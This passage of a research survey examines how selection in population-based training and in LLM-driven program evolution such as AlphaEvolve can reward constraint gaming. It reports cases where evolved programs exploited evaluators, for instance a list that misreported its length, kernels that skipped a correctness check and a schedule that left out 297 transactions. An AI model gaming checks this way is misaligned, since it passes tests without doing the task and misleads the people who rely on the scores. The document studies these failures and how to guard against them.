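| Gravitar | +4% | +8% | +12% | +26% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | −2% | +8% | +32% | +38% |
| Enduro | +7% | +18% | +7% | +6% |

With ten networks, population-based training did worse than random search on two games. On Amidar its results also varied more than twice as much between repeats. Jaderberg and colleagues call the method greedy, meaning that it favours whatever scores best now, and attribute the poor results to a lack of variety in small populations. They recommend at least 20 networks.

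They also tested the method's two halves separately, with 20 networks on four levels of a 3D game environment. In one version, losing networks copied only the winners' settings, and in another only their weights.

| Level | Random search | Settings only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Water maze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
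| Random-goal maze | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

Copying both weights and settings beat random search on every level. Copying only weights beat it on two levels, and copying only settings beat it on one, perhaps because settings that suit a better-performing network's weights may not suit those of a worse one.

Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for an image-generation run and an Atari run. In each run, every network in the final population descended from a single initial network. This is expected eventually in any process where new members are only copies of existing ones, since a family line that dies out can't return. However, several large families survived for a long time first, and networks that share an early ancestor may have diverged a great deal through later training.

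These runs had no constraint, so they don't test prediction 2, that a strict rule narrows a population to descendants of the first compliant candidates.

### Why an early winner can be a poor choice

A high learning rate speeds up training but makes the weights fluctuate, because each training step uses a different random batch of data. Lowering the rate reduces the fluctuation, which improves the score almost at once, but it slows all later progress.

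A toy network with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows the effect. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is ½*a*² + ½ × 0.01*b*². A training step with learning rate *η* changes the weights as follows:

*a* ← *a* − *η*(*a* + *z*)

*b* ← *b* − 0.01*ηb*

where *z* is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the long run, the noise keeps *a*'s share of the loss at an average of ½*η*/(2 − *η*), which is 0.17 for a rate of 0.5 and 0.01 for a rate of 0.05. Suppose two identical networks have trained at 0.5 for long enough to reach that average, *b* is still 10, and one of them now switches to 0.05:

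| Steps after the switch | Average loss at 0.5 | Average loss at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 500 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Selection after 20 steps would favour the network with the lower rate, although its loss would be almost twice as high as the other network's after 500. The best plan is to keep the high rate for most of the run and lower it near the end. Switching after 450 steps reduces the loss to 0.02.

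Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured this problem on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark. A population of 50 networks cut its learning rate from the start. A new network trained with the schedule this population found classified 71.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 76.6% for a network trained with a hand-tuned schedule.

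### Groups that select on different timescales

Dalibard and Jaderberg's remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups and selects by current accuracy in only one of them. In the other groups, a network's score depends on how fast it could improve, so a network with a high learning rate can survive while its accuracy is still poor. To measure this, a separate network called an evaluator copies the network's weights and trains them with the settings of a network in the next group down. If the evaluator overtakes that second network, the second network receives the evaluator's weights. In the largest version, four groups of eight networks shared 18 evaluators. Its schedules reached 76.5% accuracy, about the same as hand tuning.

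The method assumes that if two networks have similar accuracy and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) consider this a strong assumption and prefer to wait and measure long-term performance directly. They divide 32 networks into four groups of eight and run selection in them every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps, respectively.

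Networks can also move between groups. If a network from a slower group outscores one in a faster group, the faster group copies the better network's weights and settings. In the other direction, the slower group copies only the weights, so a learning rate that a fast group has cut too early can't spread.

The next table gives average scores for simulated robots learning to move, over seven repeats and excluding the extreme results. "Separate" means 32 networks that never copy each other.

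| Robot | Separate, 50 million steps | Standard method, 50 million | Separate, 1 billion | Standard method, 1 billion | Four groups, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

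After 50 million steps, the standard method was ahead of separate training on three robots. After a billion it was ahead only on Hopper, and on Walker2D it had barely improved. On Humanoid, one standard population stopped improving after 340 million steps. (Running on one leg is a typical trap there, because it scores well and every small departure from it scores worse.)

Doulazmi and colleagues then gave every network the same fixed settings, so that selection could only copy weights. The standard method still did worse than separate training on some robots, so copying alone can do harm, even when selection cannot lower the learning rate too early. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, copying weights helped, but letting selection change the settings as well made the results worse. The population can therefore fail in two ways, by losing its variety or by settling on settings that favor short-term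 gains.

### Restarts

In *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) restart the population to restore lost variety. They use only eight networks and start with frequent selection, every 1% of the training budget. When the best score stops improving, or improves too slowly compared with earlier progress in the run, the program restarts the population and doubles the time between rounds of selection.

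At a restart, half of the networks get new random weights. For the other half, the program takes the best networks' weights, shrinks them to a fifth of their size and adds noise, which preserves a trace of what those networks had learned. In tests on four tasks, the results were much worse when the program kept the weights intact or discarded them all, and even worse when it kept the time between rounds constant. The new random networks also start new family lines, which the original method can't do.

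Across eight image and robot tasks, the restarts clearly beat five earlier variants whose interval between rounds had not been tuned for the task. Chebykin and colleagues also tried four intervals for each variant on each task and kept the best, which takes four times the computation. One variant then scored slightly higher than the restarts, but the difference could be due to chance. FIRE PBT did worst, probably because eight networks are too few to divide into groups.

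These results support the first half of prediction 5, that keeping varied candidates helps the search. None of the tasks had a rule to break, so they could not test the second half, that this variety leaves more rule-breakers in the pool.

### Population-based training of language models

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, November 2026) applied the method to language models that learn from automatically checked answers. It used eight models per population and made copying rarer to protect diversity. The program can change only models in the bottom quarter, and what it does to each depends on how far that model trails the best one. If the best model has an accuracy of 78% and the population's standard deviation is 2 points, a bottom-quarter model at 75% keeps its weights and gets new settings. The program replaces a model at 73% because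 it trails by more than 5% of the best score.

On a set of logic puzzles, they compared this with eight models trained separately, starting either from well-tuned settings or from plausible but poor ones. The table gives average test accuracy over the last fifth of training:

| Method | Tuned start, all eight | Tuned start, best model | Poor start, all eight | Poor start, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
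| Separate training | 75.4% | 78.0% | 40.9% | 45.9% |
| Copying only | 77.7% | 77.8% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| Copying and new settings | 77.6% | 78.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |

From the poor start, the models trained separately collapsed, while the population recovered. From the tuned start, the method raised the average by about two points, but a developer who kept only the model that scored best on the validation questions would have gained almost nothing. The gains were larger on other tasks. On one mixed set, the best model's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 64.1%, and the standard deviation across the eight models fell from 3.4 points to 0.6.

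Before these experiments, Xu and colleagues repaired faults in the puzzles' automatic checkers. In two arithmetic puzzles, the checker accepted operations that the rules forbid. In a sliding puzzle, about half of the boards had no solution, so a model could earn half the score by always answering "no solution". The same checkers supply the training reward and the selection score. If a model found such a trick, training would make the trick more common in its answers, and selection would copy the model. Repairing the checkers was the right choice for the researchers' purposes, but it meant they could not measure this combined effect.

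The evaluation temperature controls how random a model's answers are during evaluation. Selection can change it without affecting training, which always uses a temperature of 1. In the runs from a poor start, the median evaluation temperature fell from 0.1 to 0.057, close to the minimum allowed value of 0.05. This is harmless here because users could choose the same temperature, but it shows that selection can raise a score by changing how the evaluation runs, without changing the model's weights.

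### When the selection score differs from the training loss

*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) models such populations mathematically. Gradient training quickly changes the weights *θ* to reduce a loss *L*(*θ*, *h*), where *h* stands for the settings. Selection slowly changes the settings to raise a separate fitness function *F*(*θ*, *h*). A network becomes a parent with probability proportional to e^(*αF*), where *α* is the selection pressure.

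If training between rounds lasts long enough, the weights forget where they started. Under simple assumptions about the noise, their density *μ*(*θ*|*h*) is then proportional to e^(−*βL*), with a larger *β* for less noisy training. Selection acts on what Borghi and colleagues call the effective fitness, which for *α* = 1 is

*F̄*(*h*) = ln ∫ e^(*F*(*θ*, *h*)) *μ*(*θ*|*h*) d*θ*

In one of their examples there are two weights, and the fitness is 1.2 − *θ*₁² − *θ*₂², so the best weights are (0, 0). Training instead pulls both weights towards a biased target *b*, with noise of strength *s*, and selection can change both *b* and *s*. The settled weights have mean *b* and variance *s*²/4, which gives

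average fitness = 1.2 − 2*b*² − *s*²/2

effective fitness = 1.2 − ln(1 + *s*²/2) − 2*b*²/(1 + *s*²/2)

If *b* is 1, raising the noise from 0 to 1 lowers the average fitness from −0.8 to −1.3 but raises the effective fitness from −0.8 to −0.54. The noise makes most networks worse, but it brings a few close to the optimum by chance, and those get most of the copies. The next period of training then reverses this gain. In a simulation with 100 networks, Borghi and colleagues similarly found that fitness jumped at each round of selection and fell again during the 50 training steps that followed, while the loss kept improving.

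They prove two main results. As the population grows and selection becomes more continuous, chance averages out and the population follows a deterministic equation. For weights that have fully settled, they also prove that the population's average settings *m*(*t*) approach the best ones, *h*\*, to within any chosen tolerance:

|*m*(*t*) − *h*\*|² ≤ e^(−*t*) |*m*(0) − *h*\*|² + (1 − e^(−*t*)) × tolerance/2

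This requires a single best *h*\* that the starting population's range includes, and a high enough selection pressure.

The theorem doesn't conflict with the failures in populations of ten, because it assumes an infinite population, which can't lose its variety by chance, and settled weights, which rule out the short-sighted choices in the learning-rate example. The theorem does imply that the population moves towards whatever the fitness function rewards. If that function leaves out a constraint, stronger selection won't enforce it.

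### How feasible and infeasible networks rank

Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, describe what happens when a constraint applies in training but not in selection. They started from a method in which a population of networks, called actors, attempts a task while a separate learner trains by gradient descent on the actors' experience. The learner periodically replaces the worst actor. The method is related to population-based training, but mutation and crossover act directly on the weights.

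The task was to make simulated robots walk well while keeping the average torque on their motors at or below 0.4. Adding a penalty for excess torque to the learner's reward wasn't enough. Actors were still selected by reward alone, so most of the learner's experience came from actors that ignored the limit.

Hu and colleagues therefore ranked the actors by stochastic ranking, with max(0, torque − 0.4)² as the violation. An actor over the limit can still sometimes win on reward alone. The learner and each actor also have their own penalty weight *λ*, which the program updates by

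*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *η*(torque − 0.4))

where *η* is a small step size. The weight rises while the torque is over the limit and falls while it is under. On their robot benchmarks, Hu and colleagues report better results than versions that penalised only the learner, and they found that stochastic ranking contributed to the gain.

*Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses almost the same ranking for networks that control the movement of materials. It compares each network only with others given the same training problem, so a network can't rank highly just because its problem was easy.

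### An experiment that would measure constraint gaming

Both studies examined whether a ranking rule leads to good networks that obey the limit. No published study appears to have measured constraint gaming in population-based training, so predictions 1, 3 and 4 remain untested here.

A test on the simulated robots would need little compute. Doulazmi and colleagues' longest runs, with 32 networks, took about 60 GPU-hours, whereas a population of eight language models took more than 2,000. Researchers could train the networks on reward alone and apply the torque limit only in selection, checking every network from the same few starting positions. They could then audit the networks from hundreds of random starting positions that selection never uses, to identify hidden violators, the networks that pass the check but exceed the limit elsewhere.

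The comparisons described earlier for each prediction would then vary the penalty weight, ranking rule and level of selection pressure. Measured torques would show whether the winning networks cluster near the limit. The control population would copy networks equally often but choose at random which to copy and which to replace. Training on reward alone will probably raise torque in every run, so only a faster rise under selection than in the control population would count as evidence.

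One run would be weak evidence, because a single lineage usually takes over eventually anyway. If researchers started each run with 32 similar networks, one of them a known hidden violator, each network would have the same chance under random copying of becoming the ancestor of the whole population. The violator's line would then take over in about three of 100 runs. If it took over in ten or more of 100 runs with selection, chance would be an unlikely explanation. A hundred such runs would take about 6,000 GPU-hours, roughly as many as three of the language-model populations.

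## Evolving programs with language models: AlphaEvolve and similar systems

Population-based training copies networks and makes random changes to a few of their settings. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, evolves computer programs instead, and a language model writes the changes. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested it on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several, but it also exploited flaws in the scoring code. Other researchers have since found similar exploits in related systems. They have also found that evolution sometimes does little better than asking a language model for many independent programs.

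### How the loop works

The user writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which AlphaEvolve can't edit. The system then repeats four steps:

1. Choose some of the better-scoring programs from a database.
2. Put them in a prompt, along with the problem description and any advice from the user, and ask a language model for a changed version.
3. Run the new program within a fixed time limit and score the result.
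4. Add the program and its score to the database.

For example, suppose the task is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. An ordinary search would add or remove one line at a time, but AlphaEvolve can change a program that draws the whole network. The best network has 175 lines and a very regular structure, so a short program can describe it, while most mediocre networks have no short description. Searching among programs therefore favours regular solutions.

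A call to a language model takes far more computation than changing one line, however, so Georgiev and colleagues mostly used what they call search mode, in which each program in the population is a search method. The program receives the best construction found so far, has perhaps 100 seconds to improve it, and is scored on the best construction it finds. A single call to the language model can lead to millions of trials that each take little computation. Programs that explore widely tend to do well early in a run, while those that make fine adjustments do well later.

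Like Deb's beams, these populations need variety. Many systems divide the population into islands, which evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, combines islands with an archive of earlier programs. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only the strongest language model sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one. They suggest that the cheaper model's ideas were worse on average but more varied.

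### Results on 67 problems

Some of the improvements were small, but on problems mathematicians had long studied. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one; the previous record was 592. It also fitted 11 unit cubes into a larger cube with sides of 2.895, down from 2.912. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours.

Other results depended on expert advice. One problem asks for a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record of 2.6571 (lower is better) until the researchers gave it code for a known family of such sets. It then reached 2.6390. On another problem, it found a sequence of 200 terms without a hint and 380 with one, but the longest possible sequence has 1,160.

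### Conditions checked at only some points

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited the set-up of a problem instead of solving it. One cause was that the evaluator checked a condition only at certain points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, an evaluator might check that a function is never negative between 0 and 1 by testing it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function −sin²(100π*x*) would pass because it is zero at all 101 of these points, even though it is negative everywhere between them.

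Something like this happened on the first problem they tried. The task was to find a function *f* that makes the following quantity as large as possible, where the minimum is over all shifts *t* from 0 to 1:

min ∫ *f*(*x*) *f*(*x* + *t*) d*x* / (∫ |*f*(*x*)| d*x*)²

Mathematicians had already proved that it can't exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and in every run it eventually produced a highly irregular one that exploited the approximate integration and got an impossibly high score. The researchers did not go back to this problem, but they write that they would now allow only step functions with fixed-width steps, which had worked on similar problems. A computer can calculate their integrals exactly, so there are no gaps between sample points to exploit.

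They did repair another evaluator. The problem was to find how few triangles a large network can have when a given share of its pairs of points are connected. A network with half of its pairs connected needs no triangles, but if two-thirds are connected, at least 22.2% of all groups of three points must form triangles. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each plotted as a point on a chart. The evaluator joined these points with straight lines, and the aim was to minimise the area under them.

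The computed area soon fell below the true minimum. The true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass underneath. Halfway between the two cases above, with 58.3% of pairs connected, the straight line gives 11.1% triangles, but no network can have fewer than 11.9%. AlphaEvolve spaced its networks so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

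The repaired evaluator uses two facts that hold for all networks. Removing connections never increases the minimum share of triangles, and adding connections increases it by at most three times the added share. Each network therefore sets an upper limit on the curve to either side of it. With only the two networks above, the limit at the halfway point is 22.2%, which is far too high, but adding more networks lowers it. The repaired evaluator can make a set of networks look worse than it is, but never better. Using this evaluator, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

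On some problems the researchers blocked an exploit in advance. One problem was to find how many infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch each other. Rounding errors could make two nearly parallel cylinders seem to touch very far away, so the evaluator required every contact to be inside a cube with sides of 100. For the touching spheres, the evaluator accepted tiny overlaps, but the researchers then proved that an exact arrangement existed nearby. Without such a proof, a tolerance can produce a false record, as it did on function g05.

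An unexpected score can come from the researchers' misunderstanding of the problem rather than a fault in the evaluator. On a problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve kept falling short of a value that the researchers believed it could reach. When they examined its best polynomials, they realised that they had overlooked the effect of one of the problem's conditions, which made the value impossible.

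### A list that misreported its length

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Several of the mathematicians published papers based on their findings, but exploits were common. One participant reported that a program had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length".

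These programs are written in Python, which lets a programmer define a new type of object and specify its length. If an evaluator uses that length to measure a candidate's answer, a list of three items can be counted as having a million. AlphaEvolve can't change the evaluator, but it doesn't need to for a trick like this, because the evaluator relies on an object that the candidate supplied. Copying the items into an ordinary list before counting them would probably have prevented this.

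Bäuerle and colleagues also added a critique agent, a language model with a prompt describing known exploits, to examine each experiment's set-up before the run started. They report that it caught common exploits well, but that new ones still often emerged during runs. They give no figures for either claim, so it is hard to say how much the agent helped. Many users dealt with exploits by starting a short run, checking its output, fixing the evaluator and starting again.

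In February 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves kernels, the small programs that do calculations on graphics processors. The company reported that some of them were 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. After outside users tested the kernels, it acknowledged that the system had found a memory-handling flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company then tightened its tests and said it would revise its paper. The pressure to exploit such flaws is unusually strong in this kind of search, because a kernel that skips the calculation will nearly always be faster than one that does it.

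### What changes when a language model writes the mutations

Avida's organisms took many generations to evolve a response to the test inputs. A language model may find an evaluator's weak points much faster, because it can read code. On one of the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve had to stack blocks to reach as far as possible over the edge of a table. For five blocks, the limit is ½(1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ⅕), or about 1.14 block lengths. The scoring function rejected any stack that was within a small tolerance of toppling. Within a few rounds, the language model worked out the formula for the limit and placed the blocks short of it by twice the tolerance.

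The solution was correct, and the model did nothing wrong. But the model went straight to the measured limit, which fits prediction 3, that winners cluster near that limit. If the tolerance had instead allowed stacks slightly past the toppling point, the same reasoning would have led to an invalid stack.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of advice for AlphaEvolve's users, recommends keeping the scoring code in a file that the language model can't see. It also suggests several automatic checks:

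- Reject programs that use certain commands, such as those that access the operating system.
- Confirm that the program has changed only the part of the code that it may change.
- Run each program twice on the same input and compare the results.
- Be suspicious of programs that finish within microseconds, since they have probably stored the answer.
- Test the winners on new data after the experiment.

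These are sensible precautions, but most of them target known tricks. The list with the false length could probably have gotten past them all, since it needs none of the forbidden commands and returns the same false length every time.

### Weaknesses that the evaluator did not measure

An evolved program can also be worse than the original in ways that the evaluator never tests. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AICHILLES*, looked for such weaknesses in 30 evolved programs, which came from three evolutionary systems, two language models and five computing tasks. Their tool, also named AICHILLES, searches for valid inputs on which the evolved program does worse than the human-written program it started from. It found 49 distinct weaknesses:

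| Weakness on some valid input | Number found |
|---|---|
| Takes much longer to run | 25 |
| Uses much more memory | 11 |
| Crashes or gives an invalid result | 7 |
| Gives a worse solution | 6 |

One of the crashes came from a program for large AI models made up of many parts called experts. It sets the number of copies of each expert so that no processor has too much work. The original program adds one copy at a time, always of the expert with the highest load per copy. An evolved version adds up to 20 copies at a time from a list of the busiest experts. With only eight experts, the list has eight entries, and the program crashes when it tries to read a ninth.

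Evolution also tended to make programs longer and more complicated. On the task of assigning AI models to processors, the original program had 45 lines and one evolved version had 456. The evolved version scored higher on the evaluator's test cases, but its running time grew much faster with the number of processors.

Many of these weaknesses aren't strictly constraint gaming, because the user never stated a limit on memory or running time for large inputs. Zhou and colleagues also compared the evolved programs only with simple originals. An engineer who spent weeks improving a program's score on the same test cases might well have introduced similar weaknesses.

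### Google's advice to raise the penalty weight

Users of AlphaEvolve can write a constraint as a penalty. Google Cloud warns that the system may then score higher by ignoring the constraint, which is the failure in prediction 1. It recommends increasing the penalty's weight "substantially". If violations continue, it recommends adding an explicit instruction to the problem description, for example that any solution violating the constraint is invalid regardless of its score.

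The penalty weight needed depends on the problem, but users can sometimes work it out in advance. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' problems, AlphaEvolve had to choose as many of the numbers from 1 to *N* as possible so that every pair of chosen numbers met a certain condition. The score was the share of numbers chosen minus the number of pairs that broke the condition. The share can't exceed 1 and each bad pair subtracts 1, so a weight of 1 is enough to ensure that only a valid set can have a positive score.

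The advice has a known drawback. On the welded beam, large weights led every population to a feasible design, but usually an expensive one. This is probably less of a problem when a language model evolves programs, for three reasons. The user supplies a working program to start from, so the population doesn't have to find a feasible candidate by luck. A language model can also replace a program's whole approach in one step, which makes it easier to escape from a population of near-copies. And in search mode, a program can try invalid constructions as it searches, as long as the one it returns is valid.

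But very strict scoring can slow the search. For the touching cylinders, Georgiev and colleagues considered counting the contacts and giving minus infinity to any illegal arrangement. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster because it measured progress toward a solution. In the user study, one participant's search for the fewest planes that cut every edge of a shape made no progress when only complete solutions counted. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested scoring partial solutions but setting the penalty for missed edges "pretty high". A large finite penalty is therefore often better than rejection, since it still distinguishes near misses from solutions that are far from valid.

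#### A test of warnings and penalties

Zhou and colleagues compared written warnings with penalties, although they did not vary the penalty's size. They used AdaEvolve, an evolutionary system that adapts its search strategy during a run. In one version, the prompt warned the language model about all four types of weakness. In another, AICHILLES tested every new program, and any program with a weakness received a penalty of −100. The language model also received the input that had exposed the weakness. (The −100 presumably replaced the program's score, because subtracting 100 would have made little difference on a task with scores in the thousands.)

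| Task | Human-written program | Evolved | Evolved with warnings | Evolved with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying experts | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.153 |
| Assigning models to processors | 21.89 | 26.25 | 24.22 | 21.89 |
| Ordering data for prompts | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| Scheduling transactions | 2,725 | 4,081 | 3,185 | 2,832 |
| Sending data between clouds (cost, lower is better) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 | 627.1 |

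With warnings alone, the final program for every task still had at least one weakness. This is evidence against the second half of Google's advice, although a warning about four broad types of weakness is vaguer than an instruction about one specific constraint. With the penalty, AICHILLES found no weaknesses in the final programs. But AICHILLES had also helped select those programs, so a different test might have found some.

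Compared with ordinary evolution, the penalty lowered the score on three tasks, raised it on one and left it unchanged on one. The improvement over the human-written program fell from about 50% to 4% on transaction scheduling and disappeared on assigning models to processors.

Part of this loss may come from meeting the constraint, if the high scores had depended on breaking it. But it could also be the welded-beam problem. The human-written program is always feasible, because it can't be worse than itself, so it beats every penalised program, however promising. A search could easily stay close to it. Runs that kept a few penalised programs as parents, but never returned one as the final answer, would help to separate the two explanations.

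As with the welded beam, raising the penalty weight stops helping once every program with a measured violation ranks below every valid one. Any remaining violations must come from invalid programs that the evaluator wrongly accepts or that the language model keeps proposing. An explicit instruction to the model might reduce the number of invalid proposals, which no penalty on a string of random bits could do.

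### Does evolution beat independent sampling?

Evolution may not be responsible for these systems' successes, because a language model might have found the same solutions if the researchers had asked it for many programs separately and kept the best. In *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Tang and colleagues tried this on nine problems from the original AlphaEvolve paper. Independent sampling matched AlphaEvolve on two, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on eight. They suggest that some of the credit belongs to the people who formulated the problems in a way that made them easy to optimise.

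Comparisons also depend on whether researchers count programs or tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Most papers give each method the same number of programs, but an evolved program uses more tokens because its prompt contains earlier programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that a new program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens with evolution and 4,000 to 6,000 with independent sampling. Giving both methods the same number of programs therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

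They repeated the comparison with equal numbers of tokens, using three evolutionary systems and five tasks, and later added two more language models on some of the tasks. The ranges in the table cover the three systems:

| Language model | Task | Evolution's advantage over sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Heilbronn problem | 23% to 28% |
| GPT-5 mini | Four other tasks | −1% to 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heilbronn problem | 17% to 26% |
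| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Circle packing | 1% to 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sending data between clouds | 53% to 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Scheduling transactions | 15% to 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Assigning models to processors | 6% to 15% |

(The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible.)

How much evolution helps evidently depends on both the task and the language model. On the task of sending data between clouds, evolution gained almost nothing over sampling with GPT-5 mini, but with Gemini it outperformed sampling by more than half. The comparison somewhat favours sampling, because the evolved programs were still improving when the sampling budget ran out. All three models tested are small, and evolution might help stronger ones either more or less.

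#### Forty runs and a schedule with three transactions

These figures exclude programs that exploited the scoring, which makes a large difference on one task, scheduling database transactions. AdaEvolve's best program for that task scored five times as high as the best independent sample before the researchers removed such programs, and 2% higher afterwards.

A program had to put 300 transactions, in three groups of 100, into an order that finished as quickly as possible. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all of them were included. AdaEvolve's winning program scheduled one transaction from each group and left out the other 297. Many years before language models wrote the mutations, a program evolved by GenProg had passed a sorting test in a similar way, by returning an empty list.

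Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found this program by running each system 40 times on each task for *Evolution or Illusion?*. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with such a program, with a top score of 21,277, while the best complete schedule from any system scored 4,386. The chance that an exploit wins therefore rises with the number of runs. Picking the best of three of these runs would select an exploit 15% of the time, the best of ten 44% of the time, and the best of all 40 every time. This is the weaker form of prediction 4, in which stronger selection among finished candidates favours hidden violators.

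The two runs also distorted the comparison between systems. AdaEvolve had the highest average score on this task, 4,766, while the other two systems averaged 4,255 and 4,229. If both exploits scored about 21,277, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would put it last.

Exploits also spread within runs. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, as did more than a third of all programs. This looks like the takeover that prediction 4 describes, but the language model may also have reinvented the exploit several times.

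Oved and colleagues checked the best program from each run, 120 per task, except for a few that they could not run again:

| Task | Exploit | Runs whose best program used it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning models to processors | Serves only 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Scheduling transactions | Leaves out transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Sending data between clouds | Sends no data | 2 of 113 |
| Sending data between clouds | Reports a false price | 2 of 113 |
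| Circle packing | None found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn problem | None found | 0 of 120 |

The evaluators for the last two tasks check the whole answer. For the Heilbronn problem, this includes checking that every point lies inside the triangle. The transaction evaluator lacked only one check, a count of the transactions.

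## Searching over model architectures and agent variants

Even an evaluator with no missing checks can mislead a search if a candidate's score changes from one training run to the next. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, when they used AlphaEvolve to design probes that flag requests to Gemini for harmful hacking help. These probes are small classifiers that read Gemini's internal activity. Gemini computes this activity anyway, so a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking another language model to judge each request.

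### A search through 2,500 probes

AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe, which gives every word fragment in a prompt a score and takes a weighted average. In a very long prompt, the ordinary text can dilute a few important words. Early in the run, AlphaEvolve replaced the average with a maximum, an idea that the researchers also developed themselves. Its final design was much more complicated. (Some late programs had comments about "Holographic Attention", probably because one of the prompts had asked for crazy ideas.)

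The AlphaEvolve run scored about 2,500 architectures and closed roughly half of the test-error gap between the attention probe and a perfect classifier. However, Kramár and colleagues believe the large early drop in error came from lucky seeds. A seed is the number that determines a network's random starting weights, and some happened to do well on the error measure AlphaEvolve was minimising.

The researchers later retrained the designs on more varied data and weighted the errors differently. AlphaEvolve's final design then had a test error of 2.5%, compared with 3.5% for the attention probe. The improvement is real but closes only 28% of the gap. One of the researchers' own designs did about as well, beating AlphaEvolve's in 51% of resampled comparisons.

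To reduce noise, the researchers had the evaluator train each candidate from several seeds. They also recommend starting with short runs and tracking measures that the search doesn't optimise. Another problem was that one evaluator in the project at first scored a missing response as a success.

### Choosing the best of 100 seeds

For their final comparison, Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 seeds. They kept the seed with the lowest error on validation data and then measured its error on separate test data. The table gives test errors for six of the ten types:

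| Probe | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, averaged over short windows | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| AlphaEvolve's early design | 3.7% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Attention | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Maximum instead of average | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| Linear, simple average | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Linear, moving average | 8.4% | 8.6% | 4.7% |

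Across all ten types, choosing a seed on validation data lowered the test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Choosing the best seed every time would have lowered it by 2.1 points, so validation achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. For the linear probe with a moving average, the chosen seed was slightly worse than the median, although one of the 100 seeds had only a little more than half the median error.

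Luck probably doesn't explain all of the shortfall. The validation data had no very long prompts, for example, so a seed could consistently do well on it and badly on the test data. The last column also makes the possible gain look too large, because the best seed on the test data was partly lucky and would probably do worse on a third set.

### The winner's curse

The best-scoring candidate in a noisy comparison is usually worse than its score suggests, because luck helped it win. This is called the winner's curse, and it can produce an impressive record from nothing. Suppose that 2,500 architectures all have a true error of 3%, and that a single training run measures this with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5 points. The luckiest of 2,500 normally distributed results is about 3.5 standard deviations better than average, so the winner appears to have an error of

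3 − 3.5 × 0.5 = 1.25%

When the winning architecture is retrained, its expected error is 3% again. If the search averaged four training runs per architecture, the winner's error would appear to be about 2.1%, but its lead would still be entirely luck.

If the architectures' true errors also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, half of the winner's lead is real. Its error appears to be about 0.5%, but its true error is about 1.8%.

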